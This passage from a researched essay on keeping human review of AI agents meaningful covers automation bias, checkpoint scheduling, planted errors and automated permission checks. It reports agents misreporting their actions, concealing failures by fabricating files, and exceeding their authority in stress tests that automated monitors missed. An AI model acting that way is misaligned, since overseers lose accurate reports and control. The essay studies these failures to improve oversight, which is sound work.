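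Knowing about automation bias, which Article 14 of the AI Act names as a problem, does little to prevent it. Training didn't reduce omission errors in Skitka's experiment, and the simulator pilots who shut down a healthy engine knew not to rely on the alert alone. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the law should require awareness instead of regulating the risk itself, since a system's design and the setting where people use it also cause the bias.

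For systems that identify people remotely from their face or another physical trait, Article 14 also generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is a more concrete safeguard than awareness, but a second reviewer may not reduce errors. In the same experiment that tested the training, pairs of students made both kinds of error as often as students who worked alone. Those pairs worked together, though, and the separate checks required by the Act might prevent each person from leaving the job to the other.

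Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether anyone can realistically do it at each decision. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, similarly described many common assumptions about how people monitor such systems as too optimistic.

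The Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The effect of this requirement will depend largely on what regulators accept as support. If support includes enough time to open the file, an insurer could not comply by giving a doctor 1.2 seconds for each case, however well the doctor understands automation bias.

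## What agents and interfaces can do to keep review real

A reviewer with plenty of time can still approve a bad action out of habit, or because the agent's account of it sounds right. Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty possible remedies, from enforced breaks to planted mistakes, without testing any of them. Other researchers have tested a few, mostly one at a time and on tasks much simpler than an agent's usual work.

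### Judging before seeing the answer

People rely more on a recommendation when they see it before forming their own view, so one remedy is to make them commit to an answer first. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick decision and pushes the person to think it through.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, which were wrong on a quarter of the questions. In the ordinary designs, the suggestion and its explanation appeared at once. In the forcing designs, participants either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer, clicked a button to see it, or waited 30 seconds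 for it.

| Picking the ingredient to remove | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | n/a |
| Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Answered correctly overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing designs helped people resist bad advice, although people without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed. The published averages imply that correct answers fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, so the losses from rejecting good advice roughly cancelled the gains from rejecting bad advice. For the complete decision, including the replacement, the rate of following wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance.

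These figures combine all three forcing designs. The designs' results didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that judging first works better than a simple delay.

Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. The dislike was mild on average. When asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, participants gave the forcing designs 3.62 out of 5 and the ordinary ones 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance. Even mild dislike matters if people can switch the feature off.

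The benefit also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct decisions rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding thinking. It rose from 3% to 6% among the others, which could again be chance.

Judging first is harder with a chain of actions, because someone who worked out the whole answer first would have little reason to use an agent. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue that even people who have judged first must still reason backwards from a finished output to make sense of it. They suggest automating less at chosen points in the process.

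The best point for the man to review the household agent's work would be when it matches duplicates. Before showing its matches, the agent could ask him how many accounts his household has with the storage company. The question would make him think about what the charges are for, and he would answer "two" before seeing a tidy list that treats one of the accounts as a duplicate. The software could stop if his answer conflicted with the match. He would spend less than a minute on the decision that matters and leave the letters and the budget to the agent.

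This version is only a proposal. The designer would have to know which decision the later steps rely on, and the man might start answering by habit if the agent asked the same question every week. Mitchell and colleagues make a related proposal for high-stakes moments, which is to ask a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" That may help someone who has a reason for approving, but a person in a hurry could type anything.

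### When the agent should stop

Checkpoints limit momentum and shorten the record each review has to cover. They also interrupt work, so a designer has to decide how many to use.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people use existing agents for tasks such as booking travel and processing invoices. Participants usually checked whether the final result looked right. If it didn't, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the work. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check.

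The researchers turned this pattern into a model that chooses checkpoints to minimise the expected time to finish a task correctly. It needs four main inputs:

- the chance that the agent carries out each step correctly;
- the time a user takes to confirm the work at a checkpoint;
- the time a user takes to inspect each step when looking for an error;
- the time the agent takes to redo each step.

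Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i. For each possible next checkpoint j, the model calculates:

T(i, j) = C(j) + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [D(m) + F(m) + R(m, j) + V(m − 1)]

C(j) is the time to confirm the work at step j, and V(j) is the shortest expected time to finish from there. The sum covers every step m where the first error might have occurred. For each m, it adds the time to inspect the steps up to the error (D), explain the correction (F), redo the work from m to j (R) and finish the task from the last correct step. If every step has the same chance p of being correct, the chance of no error is p^(j − i).

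The program works backwards from the end of the task. For each starting point, it chooses the next checkpoint that gives the lowest expected time. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, it placed checkpoints at nearly every step when the agent got 70% or fewer of the steps right. At 99%, it kept only the final check. When some steps were less reliable than others, it placed more checkpoints around them.

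Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and at the accuracy rates in the model, about a third of runs would be expected to finish without an error. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's checkpoints, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. Thirty-nine participants preferred the checkpoints and seven preferred checking at the end.

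Checkpoints cut task time by about 29% when the error came early in the task and by about 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, they increased task time by about 4.5%, because people had stopped to confirm work that was still correct.

These results are about speed and don't show that people caught more errors. Six of each participant's seven runs contained an error, so participants had good reason to look closely. A session of about 15 minutes also gave them little time to develop a habit of approving. The model assumes that every check succeeds, but in the earlier study with eight people, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 runs.

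The model also counts time spent waiting for the agent as the user's time. In the main study, the agent's work took up 78% of the average run. A user cooking dinner loses little while the agent redoes a step, but a checkpoint brings him back to the screen. If the model gave less weight to the time the agent spends redoing work, it would space checkpoints further apart.

### Every step, regular intervals or irreversible actions

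A designer could stop the agent after every step, at regular intervals or before actions that nobody can undo.

| When the agent stops | Main benefit | Main weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | An error can't spread unseen if the user catches it | Frequent prompts encourage habitual approval | Slow in simulations unless the agent is very unreliable |
| At regular intervals | Limits how much work needs redoing | The stop may come just after the harm | Simulations of randomly placed checks offer indirect support |
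| Before irreversible actions | The user can still prevent lasting harm | The software must recognise the action and show why it is in doubt | Proposed |

Zhou and colleagues simulated random checks at many frequencies, from about one per task to nearly every step. Tasks took longest at the extremes, and the model's schedule made them only slightly faster than random checks at the best frequency. So when all the steps are alike, the number of checks seems to matter more than their position. Checks at regular intervals would probably also work fairly well in such tasks, though the simulations didn't include them.

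But a schedule based only on time ignores that some steps can do more harm than others. If the household agent got 99% of its steps right, a model like this might leave only one check, at the end. By the time the agent made its first cancellation at step 9, there would be about an 8% chance that it had already made a mistake (1 − 0.99⁸), and the final check could come after the photographs were gone. Zhou and colleagues suggest, as future work, compulsory checkpoints for high-stakes actions whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

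A stop before an irreversible action must also show the user the decision that led to that action. In the subscription job, the checkpoint after step 8 would show the matches before the agent cancels anything. Longer jobs may need both compulsory stops before irreversible actions and spaced checks during unreliable stretches, but nobody has shown how well that combination works.

Many organisations already keep their agents' runs short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which 68% of 86 deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. Frequent checkpoints therefore look practical at work, but this figure doesn't show how well people use them.

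### Asking less often

Sorting actions by reversibility could slow habituation, because people would see fewer prompts about harmless steps. Dangerous prompts would also make up a larger share of the prompts people see. If 5 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous and software removes 895 of the safe ones, 1 in 21 of the remaining prompts is dangerous instead of 1 in 200.

Claude Code's auto mode already sorts actions in this way. According to Anthropic, its automated check is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. The check is never supposed to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command manually.

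No one has yet tested whether people review the remaining prompts better. Sorting also creates a new risk, because nobody sees a dangerous action that the software classes as safe. Whether an action is reversible can depend on facts outside the command, such as how long a company keeps files after an account closes. And a series of reversible steps can set up an irreversible one, as in the invoice example.

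Grouping related actions could help with that last problem. Mitchell and colleagues propose that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes together. However, people may skim a long batch, and the changes must still be reversible at the time of review.

An agent's accuracy alone doesn't determine how much of its work people need to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%. The systems may have differed in how well they identified the work that needed attention.

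### Planted errors and changes of reviewer

Planted errors can show whether a reviewer catches mistakes, which approval rates can't. Mitchell and colleagues suggest inserting known errors into an agent's work and treating missed ones as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers shows that measuring reviewers this way is feasible.

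AI companies could apply the same test to their own staff. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that less than 0.01% of AI agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. Outside testers have planted failures in agents' work to see what automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI miss, but no one has published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag. The proposed measure is the share of planted flaws that both the monitors and the people miss, including flaws that never reach a person, which a test of reviewers alone would leave out.

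Estimating one reviewer's catch rate precisely takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, the 95% interval for the catch rate is still about 56% to 94%. At one planted error a week, a household user would need about five months to get even that estimate. A company could get an estimate much sooner by combining results from many reviewers, but the average might not reveal a reviewer who catches almost nothing.

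It is less clear whether planted errors would make people more attentive. If 1 real prompt in 200 is dangerous, adding one planted error for every 50 prompts raises the share of bad prompts only to about 2.5%. In the visual search experiments, people often missed targets about that rare. Small numbers of planted errors may therefore be better for measuring attention than for restoring it.

Planted errors have other drawbacks. The software has to stop the planted action from running, and the errors have to resemble real ones so that reviewers don't learn to spot the tests. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. A reviewer who expects punishment for missing a test might reject anything unusual, which would improve their score but block good work.

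Moving reviewers between tasks is another proposal to counter fatigue and habit. The testers' catch rate fell after 50 prompts, so a fresh reviewer would plausibly do better, but nobody varied the length of the shift to test this. A reviewer who takes over an agent's work at step 12 also lacks situation awareness and may need time to build it, as Bainbridge's plant operators did before a shift. Changing reviewers between jobs, or giving them time to catch up first, would be safer. People who use an agent at home usually have nobody to hand over to.

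### What the agent itself can do

An agent could make review easier by pausing before destructive actions, staying within its task and reporting what went wrong. Developers try to encourage this behavior partly through written guidance.

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it to train them. Its highest priority is that Claude not undermine appropriate human oversight. If a person with proper authority tells Claude to stop an action, Claude shouldn't work against that instruction, even if it is confident in its own reasoning. Claude is also meant to be honest and to avoid inappropriately dangerous or harmful actions.

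It generally recommends good judgement over fixed rules, but says rules make more sense when errors are serious enough for predictability to be critical. It also treats excessive caution as harmful. So it doesn't require an agent to ask permission at every step, and a designer who wants a guaranteed pause before every deletion would do better to build it into the software.

Supervision requires an agent to stop when told to, but that doesn't help a user who doesn't know he should tell it to stop. Written principles also don't guarantee behaviour, and the constitution acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its ideals. A document like this, or OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, can show what a developer wants from an agent, but only an experiment with people can show that they review its work better.

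The closest evidence comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent. The agent's output was correct, failed visibly, or contained a silent defect, meaning a mistake with no obvious sign of failure. Participants who missed silent defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks, didn't look for evidence that could reveal the particular fault, or misinterpreted the evidence they had.

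An agent that reported its failures would make some silent defects visible, which should help reviewers, though the experiment didn't test such reports. A vague warning might not be enough, because some participants misread evidence of a defect.

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) proposes that an agent state, for every consequential choice, what would have made it choose differently, and that it list in its final report what it had not verified. The household agent might write: "I treated these charges as duplicates because the company names matched. I would have kept both if the account numbers differed. I did not check the account numbers." The man would then know to check the account numbers before the cancellation.

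An agent could invent such a condition, but a reader can test it. Lumbroso supports the proposal mainly with accounts of his own work with AI systems, which he presents as illustrations, not controlled evidence. The proposal also has to overcome a problem that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues encountered. Their interface stated the agent's assumptions, but people caught no more errors with it.

The agent's report may also be wrong. The most common error that Zhou and colleagues saw in their first study was a mismatch between an agent's report and its actions. One agent listed 4 July as the date it had clicked, but the screenshot showed 9 July. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by substituting sources or fabricating files, and recommend comparing agents' summaries with the raw logs. Software could make some of those comparisons, such as checking the date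 in the report against the date in the booking.

No published experiment appears to show that people catch more errors when an agent follows a developer's written principles. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same faulty work, with an honest list of unverified points for one group and an ordinary completion report for the other. They would also need to include correct work, to check whether the list just makes people reject everything.

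### Do people switch friction off?

Most of these remedies add friction, meaning deliberate effort or delay. Passi and Singh argue that supervision needs some friction so that people can inspect and redirect an agent before small mistakes grow. The objection is that people will remove the friction, leaving them less protected than they would have been by a system with less of it.

A careful approval process does little for people who turn it off, and data on Claude Code suggest that many users come close to doing so. Anthropic's figures show that 5% of command-line users had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules that amounted to nearly the same thing, such as permission to run any Python program. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely.

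People don't reject all friction, however. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 77% of participants disagreed that the intermediate checkpoints disrupted their work. But the checkpoints were few and saved time, and participants used them for only one short session. Frequent prompts that almost never reveal a problem are much harder to justify.

The stronger argument for removing routine approval prompts is that software may check the actions better than people do. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent looks for another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, the agent returns to manual approval.

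In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check missed 116 of the planted commands, and the human testers caught only 6 of those. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. People working on their own projects might catch more, but the result gives serious reason to doubt that human approval is always a useful extra safeguard.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harmful actions that users hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because an AI model graded the harm and users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the groups may have had different kinds of users or tasks.

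Automated checks can also fail badly. In tests by the safety company Apollo Research, auto mode missed 12% of synthetic attacks before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which auto mode, running with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 model, failed to block 115 of 142 actions (81%) that exceeded the agent's authority. It also blocked about 20% of acceptable actions. This account is second-hand and the test was built around difficult cases, so the miss rate in ordinary use is unlikely to be 81%, but the result shows how much the miss rate can depend on the kind of action.

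### What people would still decide

Moving routine checks to software makes sense when the software has the necessary information and someone has measured its errors on similar work. It can compare a booking date with a request or detect that a file is going to an unapproved address, and repeating these checks doesn't make it less accurate.

The storage account is different because the missing information has to come from the household. The man asked the agent to cancel duplicates, and the cancellation appears to follow his request. An automated check based on the same bank statement could make the same mistake as the agent. It might flag that closing an account is hard to undo, but the man or his partner would have to say whether they needed the files.

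People would also have to decide how much risk to accept, especially when someone else would bear the loss. Software can estimate the chance of deleting useful files, but that estimate doesn't determine whether the man may risk his partner's photographs. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even in auto mode.

Someone in the organisation has to decide which actions the automated check may approve, how often to test it with planted errors, and what failure rate would be a reason to stop using it. Passi and Singh argue that organisations should assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. Those people also need a way to see some of the actions the check approved, because reviewing only the blocked actions won't reveal any it wrongly approved.

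At home, the man could tell the agent before it starts never to close an account that holds files without showing him what they are. He could set this rule without remembering the second storage account or predicting how the agent might confuse it with the first, because he only needs to know that he doesn't want to lose anyone's files to save the price of a subscription.
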